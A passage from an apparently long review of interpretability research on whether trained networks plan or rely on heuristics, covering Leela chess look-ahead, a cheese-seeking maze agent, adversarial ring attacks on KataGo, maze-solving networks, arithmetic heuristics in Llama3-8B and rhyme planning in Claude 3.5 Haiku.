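where s(a) is the search's share of visits and π(a) is the network's probability. If the search spent 90% of its visits on a queen sacrifice, training pushes the network towards 90% for that move. A model-free agent would have to discover the value of the sacrifice from the results of its games. Evidence of look-ahead in Leela therefore doesn't show that reward alone would have produced it.

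However, the training target does not include the lines of play that the search examined, so if the network represents future moves, it does so because this helps it predict the search's result. Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should count as planning, and Leela is roughly that kind of network. Its activations can show whether one pass is enough for look-ahead, and how look-ahead combines with simpler rules. As with the Sokoban network, the design helps to some extent. The input for each square lists the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so Leela does not have to learn the geometry of chess from scratch.

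### Patching the squares of future moves

Strong players choose many moves without calculating, so Jenner's team looked for positions where calculation seemed necessary. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so the solver plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second.

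They discarded every puzzle in which a weak network with 390,000 parameters gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves. Of the rest, they kept only those in which Leela gave at least 50% to each of those moves and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

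The main test was activation patching, which finds out where a network holds the information it needs for its answer. It works as follows.

1. Make a corrupted copy of the position by adding or removing a pawn, or moving another piece, so that the winning move no longer works.
2. Run the network on the corrupted position and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original position, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones.
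4. Measure how far the log odds of the right move, log(p / (1 − p)), fall, where p is the move's probability.

A large fall means that the replaced activations held information that differed between the two positions and that later layers used. The choice of corruption affects what patching finds. If an enemy pawn appeared next to g6 and could capture the knight, even a crude rule would reject the knight move, and patching would locate only that rule. Jenner's team therefore tried hundreds of small changes to each position, looking for one that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% while barely affecting the weak network.

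In the early layers, patching had the largest effect at the changed square, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, it had the largest effect at the target of the first move, where the network's answer is read. In the layers between, it had the largest effect at the target of the third move, h4 in the example. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

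So Leela relies on information stored at a square where nothing will happen until the player's next turn. A heuristic could rely on it too. Suppose the network had learned the rule "sacrifice a knight on g6 if a rook can reach h4 and the king is boxed in". That rule depends on h4, so disturbing the information stored there would also spoil the answer. To distinguish such a rule from look-ahead, researchers have to find out what the network does with the information.

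### From the third move back to the first

When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest effect. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, which set how much information each square receives from every other square. In L12H12, the weight that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target was the largest in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting all the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect. Information about the third move thus reaches the square where the network scores the first one, and in some puzzles the network's choice of move depends on this connection.

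The researchers also found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they took the heads for the piece making that move and blocked whatever those heads carried out of the move's target square. In the example, they would block the rook heads at h4 but leave open the connection to the square the rook comes from. The network could still represent the move to h4 but not what a rook on h4 would attack. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, did little.

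This is the study's closest thing to evidence that Leela works out consequences. The heads encode how pieces move, and the network applies this at a square the piece has not yet reached. Rook heads at h4 also carry information about the current board, such as whether the file is open, which a memorised pattern might use. But a network relying on memorised patterns would need a great many of them, because the puzzles involve different pieces on different squares, whereas in Leela the same few heads matter in thousands of puzzles.

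Finally, Jenner's team trained a probe to read the third move from Leela's activations. Copying the form of an attention head, the probe scores each square y as a candidate target by

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1)

where h_y holds the activations at square y, h_1 holds those at the first move's target, and U and V are trained matrices. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece comes from. Accuracy in predicting the third move peaked at 92%, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The two matrices contain about 49,000 numbers, against 160 in the Sokoban probes, so this probe can do more of the work itself. The low score on the random network suggests that it doesn't do most of it.

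The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and in which every move is more or less forced. In a quiet position there may be no single third move to predict. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% of the original collection. In the remaining puzzles, all the effects were weaker, and the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 together. The evidence shows that Leela looks ahead in some sharp tactical positions, but not how often it does so in an ordinary game. Because Leela solves every puzzle in the set, the study could not show what happens when its look-ahead and its final answer disagree.

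### Longer lines and alternatives

Jenner's team traced one line of play. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which distinguishes search from look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined longer lines and alternative lines in the same network.

Patching the target square of the fifth move, which is the player's third turn, often affected the choice of the first move, but the size of the effect depended on the pattern of captures. The effect was strong when the opponent's fourth move landed on the same square as the third, for instance by capturing the piece there, and the fifth move went elsewhere. There was hardly any effect when the fifth move landed on the same square as the fourth. Patching the seventh move's target had small effects, and in the longest puzzles a probe predicted that target only slightly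 better from Leela than from a random network. Cruz concludes that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead but places the seventh near its limit. Five moves is a safer estimate of how far ahead Leela looks in a way that clearly affects its choice.

L12H12 was involved in the longer lines too. In some of them, it carried information from the fifth move's target directly to the targets of both the first and third moves. A planner working backwards one move at a time would pass the result from the fifth move to the third, then to the first. Leela seems to handle at least part of the line in parallel, which makes sense for a network that can't run its layers again. L12H12 mattered more in lines ending in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in the rest. With some patterns of moves, no single head stood out.

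To study alternatives, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted a definite continuation after either. Only 609 met all the conditions. Disturbing the target square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The attention head L12H12 appeared to carry information within each line separately.

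This is evidence that Leela can represent two lines at once and that each supports its own first move. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares the lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that weakens B helps A, even if no part of the network compares their outcomes. The effects were also modest, and the groups ranged from 36 to 111 puzzles. The evidence doesn't establish search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, because nobody has found a value in Leela for each line's predicted outcome. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

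### Reading the preferred move at each layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; current version 2026) examines the puzzles that Jenner's team left out, those that Leela gets wrong. The network is the same, though this paper gives its size as about 95 million parameters.

The researchers' main tool was the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped early. To read layer 6, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keep the rescaling steps that the activations would normally pass through, and feed the result to the usual output stage. This gives a complete set of move probabilities after every layer. The network was not trained to produce moves from its intermediate layers, so these readings might have been meaningless. To check them, the researchers had the layers play chess against one another.

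The table shows each layer's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, and the moves that layer favoured in one puzzle. Black wins that puzzle by sacrificing a knight on g3 with check. After a pawn captures the knight, Black checkmates by moving a rook to h6.

| Reading taken after | Elo rating | Probability of the knight sacrifice | Top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 7% | Queen to f2 |
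| Layer 2 | 730 | 2% | Queen captures on b2 |
| Layer 6 | 997 | 27% | Knight sacrifice |
| Layer 9 | 1055 | 19% | Queen check on g1 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 28% | Rook to h6 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 49% | Knight sacrifice |
| Full network | 2268 | 88% | Knight sacrifice |

Playing strength rises with depth, quickly at first, slowly in the middle and steeply in the last few layers. In the puzzle, the preferred moves at successive layers seem to follow increasingly refined heuristics, from queen moves to captures to checks. Layer 12's choice, which Sandmann's team describe as a positional rook move, is also the mating move played one turn too early. The lens may be decoding the network's representation of the third move there as a candidate for the first, though one example can't establish that.

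### Forgotten puzzles

In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner's team, they found 8,648 of them, alongside 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so Leela could finish the winning line if someone else started it. The same pattern appeared in four other versions of Leela.

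The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6%. In 68.3%, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor directly attacks anything. In 63.4%, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads, and only the final feed-forward part displaces it.

To test whether failed look-ahead could explain this, Sandmann's team repeated the earlier experiments on forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. In over a tenth of puzzles, removing the special weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5. In one forgotten mate in two, removing it reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

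The researchers conclude that look-ahead operates normally in forgotten puzzles. The evidence supports this well on average, but some of the solutions that appeared midway could have come from a simple rule, because the middle layers favor captures and checks, which are often the right moves in these puzzles. The researchers ran a more direct test on the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the right move ranked first after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. They removed the special weight in L12H12 and the matching weight in a second head, L13H3. The right move then lost first place in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they removed each head's largest other weight. This ties a substantial minority of the solutions to look-ahead. The true share may be higher, because the same information could reach the first move's square by other paths.

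The network's second output, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In forgotten puzzles, it gave an average win probability of 21.6%, which rose to 75.6% when the researchers played the right move and ran the network again. The first estimate was much closer to an average over the moves that Leela's policy was likely to play (23.0%) than to the value of the best move, which value iteration would use. The winning line therefore had little effect on the value estimate until its first move had been played.

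### Steering against safe play

The quiet moves suggested that a learned preference for safety was overriding the solutions. Sandmann's team measured this preference with formulas from an old version of Stockfish, another chess engine, that score features such as king safety and threats against a player's pieces. For each layer, they averaged the change in a score over all legal moves, weighted by the layer's probabilities. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

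For each score, they then calculated the direction in activation space that most increases the network's preference for it, and added or subtracted a fixed amount of it at every square. The best setting made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats and acted at layer 13, just before solutions usually disappear. They chose this setting on a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, then applied it to the forgotten puzzles and recovered 71.7% of them. In the general collection, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random directions had much less effect.

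The experiment shows that a preference for safe play helps cause the failures. It is less clear that steering releases a solution that look-ahead had already found. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general collection that no layer had solved before, and those puzzles had no visible earlier solution to release. Aggressive moves often solve puzzles. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that makes such moves more likely will recover some solutions.

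The researchers considered this objection and found that scores better at identifying captures, checks and similar moves did tend to work better for steering. But three of the four safety scores, including the one for the opponent's threats, worked clearly better than this relationship predicted. Steering the network with the look-ahead weights removed would test the objection directly. If the solutions still returned, look-ahead would not be their source.

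The search that Leela was trained to match does not avoid these moves, so imitating it does not explain why the network does. When Sandmann's team ran this self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the reading after layer 13 was closer to this target than the network's actual output, so the last layer made the answer worse by the standard Leela was trained on. The last layer still improves play overall, as the ratings show, because most positions that look too dangerous for a sacrifice are in fact too dangerous for one.

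### When one network contains both

Look-ahead and a heuristic can both influence the same decision. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that look-ahead adds 2 to the log odds of a sacrifice and a preference for safety subtracts 3, with everything else balanced. The total is −1, so the network is less likely to play the sacrifice than to decline it. The real network doesn't simply add the two effects.

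| Condition | Log odds | Probability of the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | −1 | 27% |
| Look-ahead removed | −3 | 5% |
| Preference for safety halved | +0.5 | 62% |

Look-ahead makes the sacrifice more than five times as likely here, but the network still plays another move. Someone who saw only that move would wrongly conclude that the network had not looked ahead, and a researcher who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would wrongly expect the sacrifice.

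Whether Leela plans or uses heuristics therefore has no single answer for the whole network. The claim that it uses only heuristics fits the evidence poorly, because blocking what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached changes Leela's present choice of move. But it would also be wrong to call Leela a planner and expect its moves to follow from its plans. The balance between look-ahead and heuristics varies from position to position, and measuring it takes an intervention in each one. Leela's look-ahead is also less well understood than the Sokoban agent's route-building, because nobody has yet described the whole calculation step by step.

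Ordinary planners usually let the results of planning correct their heuristics. Leela's own tree search chooses which move to examine next by finding the largest value of

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is roughly constant. Suppose the network gives a quiet move 60% and a winning sacrifice 5%, and the search has tried the quiet move 100 times and the sacrifice never. With c = 2, the second term is about 0.12 for the quiet move and 1.0 for the sacrifice. Unless the quiet move has produced much better results than the search assumes for an untried move, the sacrifice is next. Once the search has tried it and found the win, a high Q keeps the search coming back.

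In a single pass through the policy network, the order is reversed. The preference for safety acts after most of the look-ahead, and nothing later corrects it. When Sandmann and colleagues switched the full search back on, it recovered forgotten puzzles if it had enough time. It needed less time when it took its probabilities from layer 13 instead of the final layer.

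## Agents and networks found to rely on collections of rules

Leela's tendency to choose safe moves competes with look-ahead that researchers can detect. In other systems, researchers have found rules that guide behaviour but no look-ahead. The clearest examples from reinforcement learning are an agent that searches mazes for cheese and the strongest Go programs. Research on some networks trained by other methods shows more precisely what a collection of rules can do, and how easily people can mistake it for a general procedure or mistake a general procedure for a collection of rules.

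### A maze agent with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that another group had trained with PPO. The agent sees a picture of the whole maze and chooses each move with a network of 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. In training, it earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five squares at the top right. Walking to that corner therefore earned nearly the same reward as walking to the cheese.

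When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes walked to it and sometimes headed for the corner, an example of goal misgeneralisation. To find out what decided this, they took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square, the fork. Always guessing "cheese" predicted the agent's choice correctly in 71.4% of them. A regression was right in 82.4% using three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese.

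The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This looks like a heuristic, because walls can make the route between two nearby points long, so an agent that chose its destination by working out the routes would have little use for straight-line distance. But the regression still got more than one in six choices wrong, so these distances are only part of the explanation.

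About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Activity in 11 of these channels marks the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those channels with activations from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places.

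They could also redirect the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer, in a single channel. The agent then often walked towards the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track its location. The agent was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the corner.

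Another experiment used the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference representing the corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. If the network simply compared a value for each destination, one would expect both adding and subtracting to work for each destination, unless the values were already close to their limits.

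These experiments are good evidence that simple features influence where the maze agent goes, but they don't test whether it plans how to get there. The 11 channels mark a destination, whereas the Sokoban network's path channels mark the moves along the way. The mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two squares, and an agent has to pick the right branch at every junction to reach a distant square without wandering. The network may do this with something like dead-end filling, or with rules about the shapes of corridors. Probes and edits like those that Bush and colleagues later used in Sokoban could help decide between these explanations.

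### Circular groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search and learned in much the same way as Leela, so it is not purely model-free. It plans when it plays with search.

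Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, at which it is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large group in a closed ring, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

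A simple general procedure can find how many moves a group of Go stones is from capture. It marks one stone, then keeps marking stones of the same colour that touch a marked stone until none are left. Then it counts the empty points next to the marked stones. Since it marks each stone only once, it works equally well on groups that form a line or a ring. The count doesn't show whether a group can survive in the long run, but a player who keeps track of it will notice a threatened capture well before the last move.

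*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports a suggestion by KataGo's developer that the network learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on larger groups. A hypothetical example shows how such a rule could fail on a ring. Suppose the rule moves from stone to stone, adding the empty points beside each one to a running total. On a line of stones the total stops growing at the end, but on a ring the counting never stops. If the ring has two empty points left, the total grows by two on every lap, so a group in great danger would seem safe. Neither this paper nor the one by Wang and colleagues identifies the actual rule, but Wang and colleagues did find a few channels in the network's 26th layer that responded very differently when they changed one stone to break the ring.

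The failure is more surprising when search is on, because KataGo is no longer limited to a single pass of the network to judge the group. It tries out moves using the exact rules of Go, and some possible lines end in the capture, but it can examine only a tiny share of the possible lines. If the capture took 20 moves and each player had only five reasonable options every time, there would be about 95 trillion lines. The search relies on the network to choose which lines to follow and to evaluate the positions where it stops, and the network rates the ring as safe. When KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on high-end home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

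KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with such rings. A later version won all 50 of its test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues tested newer versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The table shows how new ring attacks fared against each defence.

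| Defence | KataGo's or the new program's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
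| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences increased the computation needed for an attack, and the newly trained attacker failed almost completely once the defended program searched more, but no defence removed the weakness. The new attacks differed mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and people find them all about equally easy to defend against. If training had taught the network to count a group's empty points, these differences would hardly have mattered. It seems more likely that the network learned to recognise the kinds of ring that appeared in training. The result for the vision transformer shows that convolution is not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to defend a ring. Their results go up to 2024 and do not cover later repairs.

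KataGo judges positions heuristically, but it uses those judgements to plan. An observer who saw only the lost games might wrongly conclude that it doesn't look ahead at all.

### Maze solvers that fail on loops

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran et al., 2024) examined networks that learned from 50,000 solved mazes of nine by nine squares instead of from rewards. One of them, DT-Net, applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so researchers can run it for more repetitions after training. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved every test maze up to 99 by 99 squares. The Sokoban network, by contrast, failed long zig-zag levels on boards of only 16 by 16.

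DT-Net did much worse when the mazes differed from the training mazes in other ways. The starting square in the training mazes was always a dead end, with one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starting squares with several open neighbours, accuracy on nine-by-nine mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Accuracy also fell sharply when they added loops, and repeating the block more than 30 times did not help.

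DT-Net's mistakes on mazes with loops show that it had learned dead-end filling, a method that repeatedly closes any square with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the goal. A square on a loop always has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling leaves the loop in its answer. DT-Net's wrong answers contained the same loops. On 143,000 mazes of different sizes, with and without loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

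The match is strong evidence that the network approximates this algorithm, because unrelated rules would be unlikely to produce the same mistakes. The approximation is imperfect, since DT-Net fails from some starting squares in mazes without loops, where dead-end filling always works.

More varied training can make a network more accurate on average but harder to describe as following a general procedure. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on small mazes, some of which had loops. Even a small number of loops greatly improved accuracy across the test mazes. But the new networks did less well on larger mazes, and the researchers could not match their answers to any algorithm.

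### Arithmetic by a bag of heuristics

Language models can also do arithmetic with a collection of rules instead of the procedure taught in school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models were trained to predict text, without reinforcement learning. In Llama3-8B, the main model studied, about 200 neurons in each later layer, roughly 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of its performance on these problems.

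Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the model's score for every number in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range. Most neurons that depend on both numbers act directly on the answer, while those that depend on one number often supply features for later layers. An automatic method matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

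A simplified example shows how rules like these can give the exact answer to 226 − 68. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers below 165. The first two rules both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 is also below 165. It therefore gets the highest combined score, even though no single rule does the subtraction.

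To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on the problems that type applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer. Switching off neurons from several types that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from types that did not apply. When the model made a mistake, it usually had enough relevant neurons, but together they supported the correct number slightly less.

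The researchers defined the types themselves, so other categories might describe the neurons better. Llama3-8B reads a number up to 1,000 as a single unit, which makes the school method of working digit by digit hard to apply, so models that read one digit at a time could have learned a different method. The study covers only answers given without written working.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) give the term "bag of heuristics" a more formal meaning in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They define a heuristic as a rule based on simple cues that gives the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities. "The larger number wins" is an example, since it picks 110 cm. A bag of heuristics explains the model's preference between quantities q₁ and q₂ as a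 weighted sum of such cues:

A(q₁, q₂) = w₁c₁(q₁, q₂) + w₂c₂(q₁, q₂) + …

where each c is a cue and each w is its weight. For one model comparing metric lengths, two cues were enough to explain 76% of the variation in its preferences when the lengths were nearly equal. The cues were which number was larger and which unit was larger. The true difference in length explained only 2%. Changing the parts of the model's activations that represented these cues also changed its answers.

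Under this definition, a rule is a heuristic only if it sometimes makes mistakes, whether or not it predicts anything. In an empty room, "walk towards the exit" is always right, so Sasaki and colleagues would not count it as a heuristic, even though an agent that follows it predicts nothing. They also point out that a weighted sum can describe a model's answers without showing which computation produced them. The same caution applies to the regression that predicts the maze agent's destination.

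### One task, several algorithms

Even when researchers identify the computation one network uses, another network may have learned a different one for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, again from correct answers. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 gives 1. The networks usually placed the numbers on circles but used these circles in different ways.

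A standard transformer learned what the researchers call the Clock algorithm. It treats each number as an angle and adds the angles, which requires multiplying parts of the two inputs. A transformer with fixed attention weights cannot easily do this multiplication, and it learned the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 6 lies in the direction of 4, and twice 4 is 8, the correct sum. The scores that the algorithms give to a candidate answer c are

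Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the inputs and w is the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, the midpoint is the centre itself, so the score is zero for every answer. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that come close still cause errors.

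The Pizza network made up for this by running several copies of the algorithm in parallel, with the numbers in a different order on each circle. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network answered 32.8% of the problems correctly, compared with 91.4% with three circles. Other networks mixed the algorithms or used arrangements that were not circles. Varying the strength of attention and the width of the network produced sharp changes from one algorithm to another.

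This limits what we can conclude about other agents from the Sokoban results. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in several networks of the same design, but a ResNet trained on the same levels could have learned a different procedure. The Pizza network also shows why experiments that remove parts of a network are hard to interpret. It can still answer some problems without one of its circles, much as Llama3-8B can without one type of rule, yet each circle carries a general formula for addition. A partial loss of accuracy shows that several components contribute to the answer, but not whether each is a narrow rule.

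### How to tell rules from planning

Failure on unusual inputs is therefore weak evidence against planning. KataGo searches through future moves but still loses ring-shaped groups of stones because it misjudges them. Dead-end filling works out which squares lead nowhere, but it fails in mazes with loops because it is designed for mazes without them. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead should fail when the important consequence comes later, and one that misjudges certain positions should fail when it reaches them. A set of rules about the present situation should fail when familiar features lead to a different outcome.

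Finding many local rules is not evidence against planning either, as the Sokoban network's kernels show. Whether the rules amount to planning depends on how they combine. In the arithmetic example, the rules act in parallel and the model adds up their contributions, whereas in the Sokoban network, each rule builds on another rule's output, which represents a situation that has not happened yet.

A test on the maze agent could use pairs of mazes that look the same near the fork and have the cheese in the same place, but differ in the position of a distant wall that determines which branch leads to the cheese. An agent that relies on nearby corridors and straight-line distances would choose the same branch in both mazes. An agent that follows the route would switch branches when the wall moved, provided that it was trying to reach the cheese in both mazes.

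Success on many such pairs would rule out simple rules, but the network might still recognise whole layouts. Researchers would then need to find where it represents the squares between the fork and the cheese, and edit that representation so that one square appears blocked. If the network plans by extending a route, the change should spread from square to square until it reaches the fork and alters the move there. If it adds up independent rules, the edit should change only the contributions of the rules that read that square.

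## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language-model agent reads a task as text, may write some reasoning, and then issues an action such as a search query, a click or a computer command. Developers usually train it first to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and later use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems.

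The second stage is model-free. One common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes as a memory-efficient variant of PPO. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then shifts the weights for attempt i in the direction

(r_i − r̄) ∇ log π(attempt i)

where r_i is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average for the group. This is the actor-critic rule with the group's average in place of the critic's estimate. (The usual version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) If two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1, the average is 0.25. Every token of the correct attempts then becomes more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every token of the others less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

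Before reinforcement learning, a language model is trained to predict text. That text contains worked solutions, travel plans, chess games and logs of commands and their results, so a network that predicts it well has to learn a good deal about the consequences of actions. A language-model agent's planning ability may therefore come from text, much as Leela's look-ahead may come from the search it learned to match. To attribute the ability to reinforcement learning, researchers have to compare the same network before and after that training.

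### Hidden steps and written steps

A language model writes each token with one run through its layers, called a forward pass. At each new token, a layer can use results from earlier tokens, but only those computed by the layers below it. A result from the top layer can therefore return to the bottom only as a written token. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared large open models with 62, 64 and 80 layers. In a 64-layer model, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a written token is about 64 layers, however long the text is.

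Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so writing 100 tokens of reasoning allows a chain of up to 6,400 layers. But it chooses each token from a vocabulary of 151,936, so a token carries at most about 17 bits from one pass to the next, whereas the Sokoban network carries 9,600 numbers from one tick to the next.

A language model could plan within a single forward pass or across its written reasoning. Nobody can read a plan made within a forward pass, and the number of layers limits its sequential steps. Written reasoning allows more steps as it gets longer. Any computation with more sequential steps than the model has layers must pass through the text, although the text may not describe that computation accurately.

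### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning inside a forward pass comes from a study of a language model writing poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network to reproduce part of the model's computation using 30 million features. Each feature is usually inactive and often stands for a recognisable concept. They then traced which features contributed to a given word.

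In the main example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it", and the model writes the second as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end.

The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" several words before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at various positions in the text, but this changed the ending only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

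This is good evidence that the model represents a future word and writes towards it, but weaker evidence that it evaluates its plans. After a first line ending in "light", the edited model wrote a line about a meadow's "verdant green", which does not rhyme. The model did not reject this plan, though a strong edit could have overridden a check for rhyme. The model held two candidates at once, but the researchers did not report finding a value attached to each.

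Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or their features miss some of the plans. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes.

### Hidden plans in models of different sizes

Three studies from 2026 looked for the same ability in open models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model has a hidden plan only if its representation of a future word causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and also shapes the words before it (backward planning).

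In their simplest test, a model has to plan one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to write "an" rather than "a", because "accountant" comes next. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. Switching off features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying these features by five often corrected the mistakes, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which seem to have a weak version of the same mechanism.

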